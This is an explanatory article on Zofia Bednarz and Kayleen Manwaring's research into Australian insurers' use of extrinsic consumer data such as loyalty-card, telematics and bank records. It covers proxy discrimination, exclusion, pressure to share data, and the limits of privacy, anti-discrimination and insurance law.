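# Zofia Bednarz and Kayleen Manwaring on insurers' use of extrinsic consumer data

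## What is extrinsic data, and how can an insurer use it?

Extrinsic data is information about consumers that they do not expect insurers to collect and use for underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure someone, at what price and on what conditions. For example, a supermarket's record of a driver's grocery shopping is extrinsic data if a car insurer obtains it without the driver's knowledge. Zofia Bednarz and Kayleen Manwaring, both Australian legal scholars, proposed the concept in *Hidden depths* (2022). Bednarz was then at the University of Sydney and Manwaring at the University of New South Wales.

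Bednarz and Manwaring's *Keeping the (Good) Faith* (2021), in the Sydney Law Review, assumes that insurers already hold consumers' data, leaves privacy law aside, and examines how far anti-discrimination law and insurance law restrict what insurers may do with that data. Their later article, *Hidden depths* (2022), in Computer Law & Security Review, examines how the data reaches insurers, using loyalty schemes and social media as examples. The summary of the 2022 argument below draws on two public accounts of the research: a University of Sydney news release, *Is your insurance company watching you online and is it legal?* (2022), and an essay by the researchers in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers.

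### Why insurers used to ask

An insurer collects premiums from many people and pays the claims of a few. If one driver in twenty makes a claim each year and the average claim costs $4,000, the expected cost is $200 per driver, and the insurer adds its expenses and a margin. To improve on a single price for everyone, it needs facts about applicants so that it can sort them into groups with different expected costs.

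For most of the history of insurance, the applicant had those facts and the insurer did not. In *Carter v Boehm*, an English case of 1766 that still shapes Australian law, Lord Mansfield observed that they "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only", the insured being the person the contract covers. Bednarz and Manwaring explain in the 2021 article that it was also more efficient to make applicants disclose what they knew than to have insurers investigate each one. So the law placed a duty of disclosure on applicants, partly to keep them from exploiting what the insurer did not know.

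This imbalance is called information asymmetry, which means one party to the contract knows more about the risk than the other. Outside data can reverse it. For example, an insurer that learns from a carmaker how a driver brakes does not need to ask, and it may know more about the driver's braking than the driver does.

### What counts as extrinsic

The University of Sydney release lists the sources of extrinsic data that Bednarz and Manwaring discuss: customer loyalty schemes, social media, website browsing history, wearable fitness trackers, telematics in cars (devices or apps that record how someone drives) and transaction history. In Australia, the Consumer Data Right lets customers have their bank pass their transaction data to an accredited firm, and an accredited insurer could require customers to do this as a condition of cover.

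Whether data from any of these sources is extrinsic depends on what consumers expect. If newspapers widely reported that insurers use supermarkets' records to set car premiums, consumers would come to expect it, and the records would stop being extrinsic even though neither the data nor the premiums had changed.

Bednarz partly anticipates this difficulty. She told the university that even people who know that insurers use their data often do not know how it translates into an assessment of risk. For example, a customer who shares five years of bank transactions under the Consumer Data Right obviously expects the insurer to have them, but may not know what the insurer is looking for. Publicity can make the practice less surprising without helping customers understand it. The definition could be made more stable by asking what consumers can *reasonably* expect, a test that the researchers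 discuss as a possible reform of privacy law, though someone would then have to decide what is reasonable.

In the 2021 article, Bednarz and Manwaring used a different term, "external" data, for anything that comes from outside the insurer's own application form. This term depends on where the data comes from, so it doesn't always match "extrinsic". For example, a driver who accepts a tracking device in return for a discount supplies external data that is not extrinsic. An insurer that studies how often its own customers pay, to guess which of them will shop around, may be using extrinsic data from its own records.

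The *Digital Platform Services Inquiry Interim Report No. 8* (2024) suggests that publicity changes expectations slowly. In it, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's competition regulator, examined firms that deal in consumer data. The report cites an estimate that an Australian who read every privacy policy they encountered would spend nearly 46 hours a month doing so. Disclosure in a document that nobody reads does little to create an expectation. The ACCC's announcement of the report, *Consumers lack visibility and choice over data collection practices*, adds a 2023 survey finding that 74 per cent of Australians are uncomfortable with companies sharing or selling their personal information. The ACCC treats this as a mismatch between practice and expectation, but discomfort does not establish a mismatch, because people can dislike a practice they fully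 expect.

### From a shopping history to a premium

The first step is to collect data, for example through a loyalty card, which ties each purchase to a named person. The researchers point out in The Conversation that groceries alone can reveal diet, household size, addictions, health conditions and social background. The insurer might buy the record from a data firm, ask the customer for it, or get it from a shop in the same corporate group. The supermarket chain Woolworths and the airline Qantas both sell insurance in Australia, and Bednarz and Manwaring noted in 2021 that both offered discounts linked to data from their rewards schemes.

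An insurer would find it hard to set a price from a list of several thousand purchases, so the second step condenses the list into a profile. The 2021 article gives the example of a model designed in 2017 by researchers at Sears, the American department store. The model turns a shopping history into a sequence of numbers, for instance 200 of them. In models of this type, customers who buy similar things generally end up with similar numbers. Sears wanted the profiles for product recommendations, but another firm could feed such a profile into an underwriting model. Bednarz and Manwaring think data brokers will probably create and sell these profiles.

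The 200 numbers are unlabelled, and no single one stands for "has children" or "drinks heavily". But together they may encode either fact, or the customer's race or religion, which makes discrimination by proxy possible. Bednarz and Manwaring conclude that neither the insurer nor the customer can know what a profile contains. That is slightly too strong, because an insurer that knew the religion of a sample of its customers could test whether the numbers predict it. Without such a sample it can't run this test, and Bednarz and Manwaring note that firms often remove sensitive traits from their datasets to comply with privacy law, which can make bias impossible to measure.

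The third step is to predict the cost of an applicant's future claims using a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions. The insurer trains the model on earlier customers' profiles and claims. The model then takes a new applicant's 200 numbers, along with ordinary facts such as age and type of car, and returns an expected cost. This use of a trained model is what Bednarz and Manwaring mean by inference.

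The last step is the price:

premium = predicted claims cost + expenses + margin

If the prediction is high enough, the insurer may refuse cover altogether.

A prediction of this kind rests on correlation, and Bednarz and Manwaring stress that a correlation across many customers need not hold for any particular one. Suppose 6 in 100 people who buy energy drinks crash in a given year, against 5 in 100 other drivers. If the crashes cost the same, the buyers' expected cost is one fifth higher. But the 94 buyers who don't crash pay the surcharge too, as does a parent who buys the drinks for a teenager without a licence. A correlation may also be a coincidence, because a model that searches thousands of features will find some that matched past claims by chance.

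Insurers have always priced people by group, even without machine learning, so a careful 19-year-old pays more because others of that age are careless. Extrinsic data makes mistakes harder to correct. An applicant can see that the insurer has recorded the wrong age and complain, but the parent has no idea that the insurer considers energy drink purchases.

This difficulty of finding out how a model reached its result is called opacity. Following the sociologist and computer scientist Jenna Burrell, the 2021 article traces it to three causes:

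- **Secrecy.** A firm that sells customer profiles keeps its method to itself as a trade secret, so the insurer that buys them receives a black box.
- **Lack of expertise.** Most people could not follow the code if the firm published it.
- **Complexity.** Some models combine so many features, in ways that shift as the model learns, that their own designers cannot give a humanly intelligible account of a result. The authors mention Deep Patient, a system that accurately predicted the onset of psychiatric disorders in hospital patients although its developers could not tell how.

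Disclosure would end the secrecy, but it would not make a complex system easier to understand. One technique for explaining a single decision produces statements a customer can use, such as "if you had driven 10,000 kilometres less a year, your premium would have been half as much". Applied to a Sears-style profile, the same technique could produce only statements such as "if the 137th number had been smaller, your premium would have been lower". The insurer may not understand the decision any better than the customer does. As the researchers put it in The Conversation, a firm that simply feeds data into a complex system will know only that it is getting a supposedly better assessment of risk.

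### Android and iPhone drivers

Even simple data, such as the type of phone a driver uses, can correlate with driving behaviour in unexpected ways. Hoenig's *Sorry iPhone Fans, Android Users Are Safer Drivers* reports that Jerry, an American insurance broker, compared 20,000 drivers over 14 days and 13 million kilometres. Jerry scored their speed, braking, turning, acceleration and handling of the phone, then grouped the scores by type of phone. Android users scored higher in every category. Men averaged 75 with Android phones and 70 with iPhones, while women averaged 75 with Android phones and 69 with iPhones. Android users who had not finished high school outscored iPhone users with doctorates.

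A website can usually tell which phone a visitor is using, so an insurer could apply this finding to anyone who requests a quote on their phone. However, Jerry measured driving scores over two weeks, not crashes or claims. Android users stayed ahead within each age group and each credit bracket, which counts against the explanation that iPhone owners are younger. But the breakdowns Hoenig describes consider each characteristic separately, and Hoenig concedes that the cause is "not clear from the data itself". The Next Web (2022), a technology news site, said more bluntly that the figures "tell us very little". Bednarz and Manwaring cite the comparison to ask what would stop an insurer from relying on it, but they do not report that any insurer has.

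### What insurers are known to do

In 2021, Bednarz and Manwaring wrote that the extent to which insurers actually used extrinsic data was "difficult to assess", because insurers keep the details of their technology secret. They could not confirm that insurers were analysing personal data on a large scale to evaluate risk, but they had some indications of it. Some British insurers had acknowledged in 2016 that they used machine learning to price motor and home cover, and there was evidence that American life insurers looked at applicants' social media accounts. The following year, the researchers wrote in The Conversation that regulators in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States had gathered evidence of insurers using big data to personalise prices.

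Much of this evidence is about how insurers analyse data and doesn't establish where the data comes from. An insurer can run machine learning on its own application forms alone. Of the early examples, only the social media accounts clearly fit the definition of extrinsic data.

A far better documented case emerged in the United States in January 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, accused General Motors of collecting and selling precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without drivers' informed consent. The carmaker had encouraged buyers to sign up for its OnStar connected-car service and a feature called Smart Driver, which many understood as a way to assess their own driving. According to the FTC, General Motors sold records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used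 the agencies' reports to set rates and deny cover. Some drivers found out when their premiums went up. One of them complained to the company that "they said nothing about reporting it to a third party".

This driver had knowingly signed up for the tracking but was surprised by where the data went. The case fits the definition of extrinsic data exactly. It ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's final order, announced in January 2026, bars General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires it to obtain drivers' express consent for 20 years.

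No evidence as direct has emerged in Australia, where the evidence is mostly about the supply of data. The data firms that the ACCC studied generally have no direct relationship with the people whose data they hold. They collect data that people volunteer, such as name and age, and data that others observe, such as browsing or a phone's movements, and infer more from both. The ACCC was concerned in particular about consumers who must give up data to get an insurance quote. It did not set out to measure how insurers set prices, and it warned that its report was not a comprehensive picture of data use across the economy.

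More recent accounts also describe data products on sale without establishing which ones insurers use. In *Insurers have a lot of data about us*, Fei Huang (2026), who researches insurance at UNSW, describes data firms that analyse browsing and social media footprints, and adds that when such data reaches Australian insurers, it is often de-identified or aggregated. One product Huang describes, sold in Britain by the analytics firm Verisk, groups whole neighbourhoods by education, affluence and court judgments. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why the same insurance risk can now produce very different prices*, notes that data firms offer risk and fraud products for use on insurance applications, but cautions that not every insurer uses all the information available. Using data to check an applicant's identity is also different from using it to set a premium. Customers cannot work out from their own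 documents which data insurers use. Huang cites a 2026 review of five motor insurers by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the financial regulator, which found that none had explained the key factors behind the premium in its quote and renewal documents.

In the largest recent Australian example of an insurer gathering behavioural data, 49,872 people entered a safe-driving contest run by AAMI, a motor insurer in the Suncorp group, between September 2025 and February 2026. AAMI's phone app scored their speeding, phone use, braking, acceleration and cornering over almost 100 million kilometres. Those who reached 95 points out of 100 went into draws for prizes worth about $90,000 in total. Entrants had to switch on location and motion data, so they almost certainly knew they were being tracked. AAMI states that the scores do not affect premiums or count against customers at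 claim or renewal time.

An insurer can profit from such data without using it to set prices. Sellers (2026) reports in *AAMI telematics contest saves Suncorp $4.2m* that Suncorp expects fewer motor claims after the contest, and that a quarter of the contest's audience were not customers. A marketing clause in the AAMI contest terms also allows the company to combine entrants' information with what the Suncorp group and its service providers already hold about them.

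Under Bednarz and Manwaring's definition, the contest data is not extrinsic, because entrants expected AAMI to collect it and AAMI says it does not use it in underwriting. If AAMI started using the stored scores to set prices, the same data would become extrinsic, because AAMI had told entrants it would not do so.

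## How could extrinsic data harm consumers?

In their 2021 article, Bednarz and Manwaring name discrimination, exclusion and unfair prices as harms that could follow when insurers analyse far more data about their customers. They also accept that detailed pricing could lower premiums for many people and encourage customers to be more careful about risks they can control. Because insurers disclose so little about their use of extrinsic data, the evidence for the harms comes mostly from related cases, such as credit cards and older insurance practices, and from simplified models of a market.

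### Discrimination

An insurer discriminates directly if it charges someone more because of a protected trait such as race or disability. It discriminates indirectly if it applies a rule that looks neutral but leaves people with the trait worse off. Proxy discrimination is a form of indirect discrimination in which a neutral-looking factor stands in for the trait.

Deleting the trait from the data does not prevent this. If people with the trait cost more to insure on average, a model trained to predict claims will give weight to anything that correlates with the trait. Bednarz and Manwaring give the example of a lender whose model has no record of applicants' sex. If sex predicted default, the model would use clothing purchases, Facebook likes and Netflix choices instead.

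Suppose 100 of an insurer's 1,000 customers have a certain disability and cost $500 a year each in claims, while the other 900 cost $400. The insurer deletes the disability field but keeps shopping records, which show that 60 of the 100 and 90 of the 900 buy a particular pharmacy product. The product has no effect on claims, but 40 per cent of its 150 buyers have the disability, so buyers cost $440 on average and everyone else about $405. If the insurer uses a model that sets prices at these averages, customers with the disability pay about $426 on average and the others about $408. As the insurer adds more data that correlate with the disability, the model can separate the two groups more accurately, and their prices approach the $500 and $400 it would have charged had it kept the disability field.

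More data can also weaken a proxy. Bednarz and Manwaring imagine a car insurer whose customers with depression have more accidents on average. If the model has every driver's accident history, signs of depression may add nothing to its predictions, and a driver with depression and a clean record would pay the same as others with clean records. Without those histories, the insurer could charge careful drivers with depression more because of other people's accidents.

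Even if an insurer tests a profile for a hidden trait and finds nothing, the trait may still be there. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that another model may find a relationship the first missed. A profile that looks harmless by itself may also become a proxy for the trait once the pricing model combines it with other inputs.

Auditors can examine the final prices instead, but here too the result depends on the method. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, analysed quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual test for proxy discrimination fits two statistical models to the prices, one with the protected trait and one without it, and measures how much the weight on another factor changes between them. A large change suggests that the factor was standing in for the trait. The standard formula overstates the margin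 of error because it treats the two models as independent, although both describe the same prices. With that formula, the test flagged none of the 34 insurers. With a corrected formula, the change was statistically significant at all 34 and large enough for a formal flag at 16.

Huang and Hooker also found that people in minority zip codes paid $34 to $158 more per year than people in white zip codes with comparable risk. They had data on zip codes rather than individual customers, and they present the results as an illustration of the method, not a definitive audit of any insurer. They also had to work with inferred protected traits, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that inferring race can distort an audit.

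### The Apple Card inquiry

A customer is much less able than an auditor to notice unequal treatment, because each customer sees only one price. In November 2019 an American technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He complained that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap in his own marriage. Both couples noticed the gaps only because they had applied for the same product and compared offers.

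The New York State Department of Financial Services then investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or indirect. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also explain its decision in every complaint, citing factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one had signed the mortgage.

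The analysis compared women and men with equivalent credit characteristics, so it could not detect inequality already present in those characteristics. The Department of Financial Services acknowledged that a lawful credit score can still reflect the country's history of racial and gender discrimination, and a lawful pricing model may pass on the effects of that history. AYstartling gap between two people may also have an innocent explanation, but it took a regulator with access to the bank's records to establish this, and an insurance customer with a surprising quote has no such access.

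### Exclusion

An insurer can also use its predictions to turn people away. In their essay for The Conversation, *Insurance firms can skim your online data to price your insurance*, Bednarz and Manwaring warn that some insurers might offer affordable cover only to people with very low risk, which would leave vulnerable consumers without any.

Insurers have excluded people without the help of AI. In 2019 the human rights commission of the state of Victoria found that three large travel insurers had issued more than 365,000 policies that unlawfully discriminated against people with mental health conditions. Bednarz and Manwaring cite this inquiry and also draw a comparison with genetic tests in life insurance. Studies found that some life insurers had ignored treatment that lowered a customer's genetic risk, and that people avoided taking genetic tests and joining medical research because they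 feared losing access to cover. Some consumers might likewise hesitate to look up a symptom if they believed that insurers could see their browsing history.

Extra data can help some people get credit. After the Apple Card's launch, Goldman Sachs gave some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they agreed to share their record of buying Apple devices. Those who succeeded received a credit limit of up to $2,500. Sharing the data could not hurt their chances, since the bank would otherwise have refused them. But the bank ended the programme after concluding that the purchase data did not make its decisions more accurate. An insurer that screened every applicant with extrinsic data could leave some of them worse off, and the data might be just as uninformative.

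### Looking for a reason not to pay

Customers can also lose their cover when they make a claim. Bednarz and Manwaring argue that wide access to data would make it easier for insurers to find grounds for refusing to pay. They cite TAL, an Australian life insurer that found such grounds using medical records alone.

The customer had an income protection policy, which pays a person who is too ill to work. She learned in December 2013 that she had cervical cancer. *Federal Court of Australia rules against TAL Life Limited* (2021) recounts that TAL accepted her claim, then went through her medical history and found that she had not disclosed depression from 2007 to 2009. The depression was unrelated to the cancer, but TAL "avoided" the policy, treating the contract as if it had never existed. It also accused her of breaching her own duty of good faith.

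She took the dispute to an ombudsman. During the dispute, TAL looked for a ground connected to the cancer, according to the Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry (2019). It asked an underwriter about symptoms she had before she bought the policy, and the underwriter advised that TAL would have refused her application if it had known about them. TAL's general manager of claims was uneasy about "trying to make retrospective decisions when the facts at the time were different". TAL told the customer about the new ground one day before a conciliation meeting in April 2015. In the settlement, it paid her $25,000 and gave up its right to recover another $25,000 it had already paid.

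TAL admitted that its reviews of claims could amount to a "fishing expedition" that took in irrelevant material. Extrinsic data could give an insurer far more material to search. For example, the insurer could check a customer's answer about smoking against five years of grocery receipts.

Insurers do have a legitimate reason to check claims, because honest customers bear the cost of dishonest ones, and the courts have not treated every investigation as wrongful. In 2021 the Federal Court found that TAL had breached its duty of utmost good faith, the duty to deal honestly and fairly. ASIC's *Court finds that TAL Life Limited breached its duty* explains that TAL had not told the customer about the investigation or given her a chance to respond, and had wrongly accused her of bad faith. The court rejected the regulator's separate allegation that TAL had misled her. ASIC's *Court finds Zurich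 did not breach duty of utmost good faith* reports that in 2023 the same court found no breach by Zurich, whose life insurance business had avoided a policy because the customer had not disclosed a history of hospitalisation for serious mental illness.

### Unaffordable cover and the pressure to share

When everyone pays the same premium, low-risk customers subsidise high-risk ones. Detailed pricing reduces this subsidy. Reducing it seems fair enough if the high-risk customer is a driver who could slow down, but is harder to defend if the customer has a chronic illness.

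Under the Consumer Data Right, sharing data is formally the customer's choice. Bednarz, Dolman and Weatherall (2022) argue in *Insurance Underwriting in an Open Data Era* that the ordinary premium would not stay the same for people who withhold their data to avoid detailed pricing. Chris Dolman was an executive at the insurer IAG but wrote in a personal capacity, and Kimberlee Weatherall is a law professor at the University of Sydney.

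An illustrative example shows the mechanism. Suppose 50 low-risk drivers cost an insurer $400 each and 50 high-risk drivers cost $800 each. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so all of them pay $600. It then offers a lower price to drivers whose bank data shows that they are low-risk, and 40 of the 50 accept and pay $400. The remaining 60 drivers cost the insurer $44,000 in total:

(10 × $400 + 50 × $800) ÷ 60 ≈ $733

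The ten low-risk drivers who kept their data private now pay $133 more than before and $333 more than they cost to insure. If five of them give in and share their data, the price for the rest rises to about $764. Sharing remains voluntary, but each person who shares makes it more expensive for the others to refuse. In the later journal version, *Consumer data right, insurance contracts and how much choice there really is* (2023), Bednarz, Weatherall and Dolman describe the result as an "effective obligation to share data".

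Bednarz and Manwaring construct a stylised market in which everyone at first pays $100. Half the customers are low-risk and cost the insurer $80, and the other half are high-risk and cost it $120. Five per cent of customers, such as new migrants or people fleeing domestic violence, have no data to share. Another 10 per cent have data but lack the skills or access to share it. Each of these groups is half low-risk and half high-risk. Bednarz and Manwaring assume that every low-risk customer who can share data does so, and that no high-risk customer does.

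Premiums fall to $80 for the low-risk customers who share their data, who make up 42.5 per cent of the market. Everyone else pays $114.78, including the 7.5 per cent who are low-risk but cannot prove it. These customers now pay almost $35 more than they cost to insure. Their premium has moved further from their true risk because insurers have more data about other people. The authors expect them to be more vulnerable than average, since people without digital access or a data history often are.

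Making everyone share their data would not solve the problem while some people have none. If insurers refused to cover those people, they would be worse off than before. If insurers accepted a declaration that no data exists, high-risk customers could falsely declare the same. The authors see no serious unfairness if everyone has the data and must share it, provided that pricing on that data is fair. The harm in their model therefore comes from combining a free choice about sharing data with unequal access to it.

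The model is deliberately simplified. It assumes that the data sorts customers without error, everyone buys the same cover, and insurers have no expenses or profits. Real insurers already use many rating factors, so bank data might add much less than it does in the model. The calculation shows how the harm could arise, but it can't be used to estimate the size of a real price rise.

Insurers could also make sharing data a condition of cover. Bednarz and colleagues note that many already refuse to quote if an applicant leaves a question blank. Applicants who typed in their answers instead might worry that an insurer would call any mistake careless, since the data could have supplied the correct answer.

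### Which practices people find fair

In *Discrimination and AI in insurance*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025) asked 999 Dutch adults from a commercial online panel how fair they found such practices. Respondents read one-sentence descriptions, such as an insurer setting the premium by postcode, and rated their agreement with the statement "I think this practice is fair" on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (completely agree).

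| Basis for the premium | Mean fairness score |
|---|---|
| Driving behaviour, from a tracker in the car | 3.30 |
| Price of the car | 3.17 |
| Age | 2.76 |
| Maximum speed of the car | 2.30 |
| Postcode | 2.14 |
| Daily steps, from a step counter (life insurance) | 2.07 |
| Gender | 1.73 |
| Colour of the car | 1.62 |
| House number with a letter, such as 10A | 1.55 |
| Odd or even house number | 1.45 |

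Some Dutch car insurers have in practice charged people more if their house number includes a letter. Respondents also objected to burglary premiums that cost poorer people more as a side effect (1.78), and to insurance sold only to family doctors (1.85) or only to unemployed people (1.88).

People rated a practice as fairer when they thought customers could influence the premium and when the practice seemed logical. Ratings of influence accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings, and ratings of logic for 84 per cent. This gives some support to rewards for careful driving. But step counters scored poorly, which suggests that people do not welcome every reward for good behaviour, perhaps because some customers cannot walk far. The importance of logic is a problem for insurers that use extrinsic data, since they can hardly show customers the logic of a profile made up of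 200 unlabelled numbers.

People with little formal education were underrepresented in the sample, making up 18 per cent of it compared with 26 per cent of the Dutch population. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues also caution that people may buy a cheaper policy even if they have called its pricing unfair. Every scenario specified exactly what data the insurer was using, so the survey did not measure how respondents would react to finding out later.

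## How far does Australian law restrict the practice?

According to the University of Sydney, Bednarz and Manwaring found in 2022 that there were "no effective constraints" on insurers' use of online and other data to set prices, apart from anti-discrimination laws. In The Conversation, they described the constraints more mildly, as "inadequate".

Bednarz and Manwaring had reached a more qualified conclusion in 2021. They found that existing law at least partly regulated insurers' use of the new technology, and that some rules, as written, looked adequate against some of the worst abuses. But insurers had a record of breaking the rules, and it was uncertain how the rules applied to machine learning.

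The two conclusions are compatible, since a rule that insurers ignore and courts have not interpreted does little to constrain insurers. They differ mainly over anti-discrimination law. The 2022 summary treats it as the exception, whereas the 2021 article found that it too was hard to apply to opaque models and that insurers complied with it poorly. The 2022 statement also covers only pricing, and contract law restricts insurers more when they handle claims than when they set prices.

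### Collecting the data

The Privacy Act 1988 governs how firms handle personal information. Bednarz and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the Act allowed a firm to use data for a new purpose without consent only if that purpose was related to the original one and the person would reasonably expect the new use. For sensitive information, the purposes had to be directly related.

Under this rule, a supermarket would generally need consent to pass shopping records to a car insurer. Setting premiums has little to do with running a loyalty scheme, and extrinsic data is by definition data that consumers do not expect insurers to use. But consent is easy to get. The Act allowed firms to infer it from a person's conduct, and shoppers who want the rewards have to accept the scheme's terms. The researchers concluded in The Conversation that insurers can get vast amounts of data through loyalty schemes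 and social media. Consumers "agree" to the terms but then have no control over how firms use their data.

In a footnote to the 2021 article, Bednarz and Manwaring write that the Act had set few limits in practice. They cite the competition regulator's 2019 inquiry into digital platforms and a 2021 report on consent that Manwaring co-wrote.

The Consumer Data Right has stricter rules. A customer's consent must be express, specific, limited in time and easy to withdraw, and the insurer cannot bundle it with other agreements. The insurer may collect only what it reasonably needs, but Bednarz and colleagues found it unclear whether an insurer "reasonably needs" someone's bank transactions merely because they would help it predict claims.

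A firm can also take data outside the Privacy Act by de-identifying it, which means removing or changing details that could identify the people it describes. De-identified data can still affect an individual's premium. Suppose an insurer buys shopping records that include ages and postcodes but no names, and finds that 30-year-olds in one postcode buy a lot of alcohol. It can charge every 30-year-old there more without holding a record of any applicant's shopping. The researchers add that someone with the right tools may be able to work out whose records have been de-identified.

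### The insurance exemptions

Four federal Acts prohibit discrimination based on age, disability, sex or race in the supply of services, including insurance. State and territory laws also cover other traits, such as religious belief. But insurers have to distinguish between high and low risks, so three of the four federal Acts exempt them under certain conditions. The table is based on *Artificial intelligence and discrimination in insurance pricing and underwriting* (2022), guidance that the Australian Human Rights Commission wrote with the professional body for actuaries.

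| Trait | Exemption based on data | Exemption where no data exists | Can customers demand the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sex | Yes | No | Yes, in writing |
| Race | No | No | Not applicable |

For age and disability, an insurer must work through a test with two limbs, in this order:

1. **The data limb.** The insurer based the discrimination on actuarial or statistical data on which it was reasonable to rely, and the discrimination is reasonable in view of the data and any other relevant factors.
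2. **The no-data limb.** If no such data exists and the insurer could not reasonably have obtained any, the discrimination is reasonable in view of the other relevant factors.

Under *Ingram v QBE*, a 2015 decision of a Victorian tribunal, an insurer cannot justify a decision with data it did not know and apply at the time. It may be unreasonable to rely on data that is out of date, incomplete or drawn from too small a sample. Even when the data is good, a court also weighs the harm to the customer against the insurer's reasons, and can consider medical opinion, the customer's own circumstances and what other insurers do.

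### Why opaque models struggle with the test

Bednarz and Manwaring distinguish two ways insurers might use AI. In one, an insurer searches applicants' social media for signs of smoking or paragliding, then applies known statistics about those risks, which it can rely on under the data limb. In the other, a machine-learning model finds its own patterns and nobody can trace a price to particular facts about the customer. In that case, they argue, the insurer is not applying known data and must show that no relevant data was reasonably available before it can turn to the second limb. Even under that limb, it must be able to identify the correlation the model uses, such as a link between driving style and crashes. On this reading, an insurer whose opaque model set higher prices for one sex would have no defence, because the exemption for sex discrimination has no second limb.

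An insurer could reply that its own claims records are statistical data, and that tests on past customers show how well the model predicts. The Australian Human Rights Commission partly supports this reply, because it counts the outputs of other models as data, but the insurer would still have to show that the discrimination was reasonable. The Commission considers unlawful discrimination more likely where a factor has "no clear and intuitive relationship to risk", as is the case with much extrinsic data. Courts have decided few cases on these questions. When the Commission surveyed actuaries in 2022, over 70 per cent of respondents were at least moderately concerned about breaching federal anti-discrimination laws when using AI.

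Insurers have no exemption for race discrimination, so they cannot charge people more because of their race, however strong their statistics. The law on proxies is less strict. A pricing rule that indirectly disadvantages an ethnic group is unlawful only if it is unreasonable, and under the Racial Discrimination Act the customer has to prove that it is unreasonable. Under the other three Acts, once the customer has shown a disadvantage, the insurer has to prove that the rule is reasonable.

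### Depression and accident records

Much can depend on the reason for a price difference, as in Bednarz and Manwaring's example of a car insurer whose customers with depression pay more on average.

In the first, only accident records matter. Drivers with clean records pay $500 and drivers with past accidents pay $900, whether or not they have depression. If 40 per cent of drivers with depression have had accidents, against 20 per cent of other drivers, the averages are:

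- with depression: 0.6 × $500 + 0.4 × $900 = $660
- without depression: 0.8 × $500 + 0.2 × $900 = $580

The $80 gap comes entirely from accident records, and any two drivers with the same record pay the same. The insurer has a good argument that this is reasonable, because past accidents are a much better guide to risk than mental health.

In the second example, drivers with depression cost the insurer $100 more than others with the same record, and the model detects depression from other data, such as pharmacy purchases. A driver with depression and a clean record now pays $600 instead of $500. Bednarz and Manwaring think the model does discriminate against people with a disability in this case. The insurer would have to show that depression itself predicts claims, even among drivers with the same accident history, and that the surcharge is reasonable.

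An insurer with an opaque model may not know which of these situations it is in. It could also face legal risk if it guesses at a customer's health. Under earlier Commission guidelines that the 2021 article cites, an insurer acts unreasonably if it infers a disability merely because someone consulted a doctor. Inferring one from a customer's shopping seems even harder to defend.

The Australian Human Rights Commission discusses a similar case, in which an insurer charges more for expensive cars because they cost more to repair, and people with some protected trait happen to prefer them. It considers this unlikely to be unlawful, provided that the type of car has an obvious link to cost, the price difference matches the difference in risk, the trait itself has no effect on risk, and customers could choose a cheaper car. A surcharge for buying energy drinks might meet the last condition, but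 only if customers knew about it.

### Do insurers obey the law?

The best Australian evidence on compliance comes from an inquiry by the Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission. *Fair-minded cover* (2019), the inquiry's report, found that Allianz, Suncorp and World Nomads, which together had about 37 per cent of the market, sold more than 365,000 discriminatory travel policies within eight months.

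The inquiry was about standard policy terms, not pricing models or extrinsic data. The Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission treats a blanket exclusion of people with mental health conditions as direct discrimination, and the tribunal in *Ingram* had already held such exclusions unlawful. If large insurers kept selling policies with unlawful terms that anyone could read, the law is unlikely to be more effective against proxies hidden in a model. The law relies heavily on customer complaints, and customers can complain only if they suspect discrimination.

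### What customers must disclose

Before 5 October 2021, consumers applying for many kinds of insurance had to disclose everything they knew, or a reasonable person would have known, to be relevant to the insurer's decision, even if the insurer did not ask about it. On the recommendation of the banking royal commission, Parliament replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation, which applies to consumer policies taken out, renewed or varied since that date. Insurers now have to ask for the information they want, so applicants no longer have to guess what matters to them.

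Bednarz and Manwaring welcome the change, because a customer can hardly guess what is relevant to a machine-learning model. But the reform also repealed a rule that required insurers to ask specific questions for certain products, such as car and travel insurance. The government expected insurers to avoid vague or overly broad questions, since the customer's duty is lower when a question is hard to answer. Bednarz and colleagues point out that this deterrent fails when the "question" is a request for data, because a customer can share years of bank transactions with a few clicks, however broad the request is.

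If a customer makes a misrepresentation, the insurer may be able to reduce its payment or avoid the contract, but not if it would have offered the same terms anyway. Suppose a driver says she parks in a garage but parks on the street. The insurer can rerun its model with the correct answer, and if the premium stays the same, the insurer cannot use the mistake against her. This could protect customers when extrinsic data had already led the model to the right price.

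### What does an insurer know?

Under the new duty, a court deciding whether a customer took reasonable care must consider any of the customer's characteristics that the insurer knew or ought to have known about. An insurer whose data indicates that someone has a cognitive disability, for example, may have to accept less careful answers. Bednarz and Manwaring also argue that insurers should not be able to refuse a claim over a misrepresentation if they already knew the truth from their data.

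It is difficult to decide what counts as an insurer's knowledge. Bednarz and Manwaring suggest borrowing the test from the older disclosure rules, under which an insurer knows what an appropriate officer knows or what its current official records contain. Courts have held that an insurer does not automatically know everything in its paper files, such as an old newspaper cutting. Bednarz and Manwaring think insurers with searchable digital records should find it harder to claim they did not know something, especially if they use AI to analyse those records.

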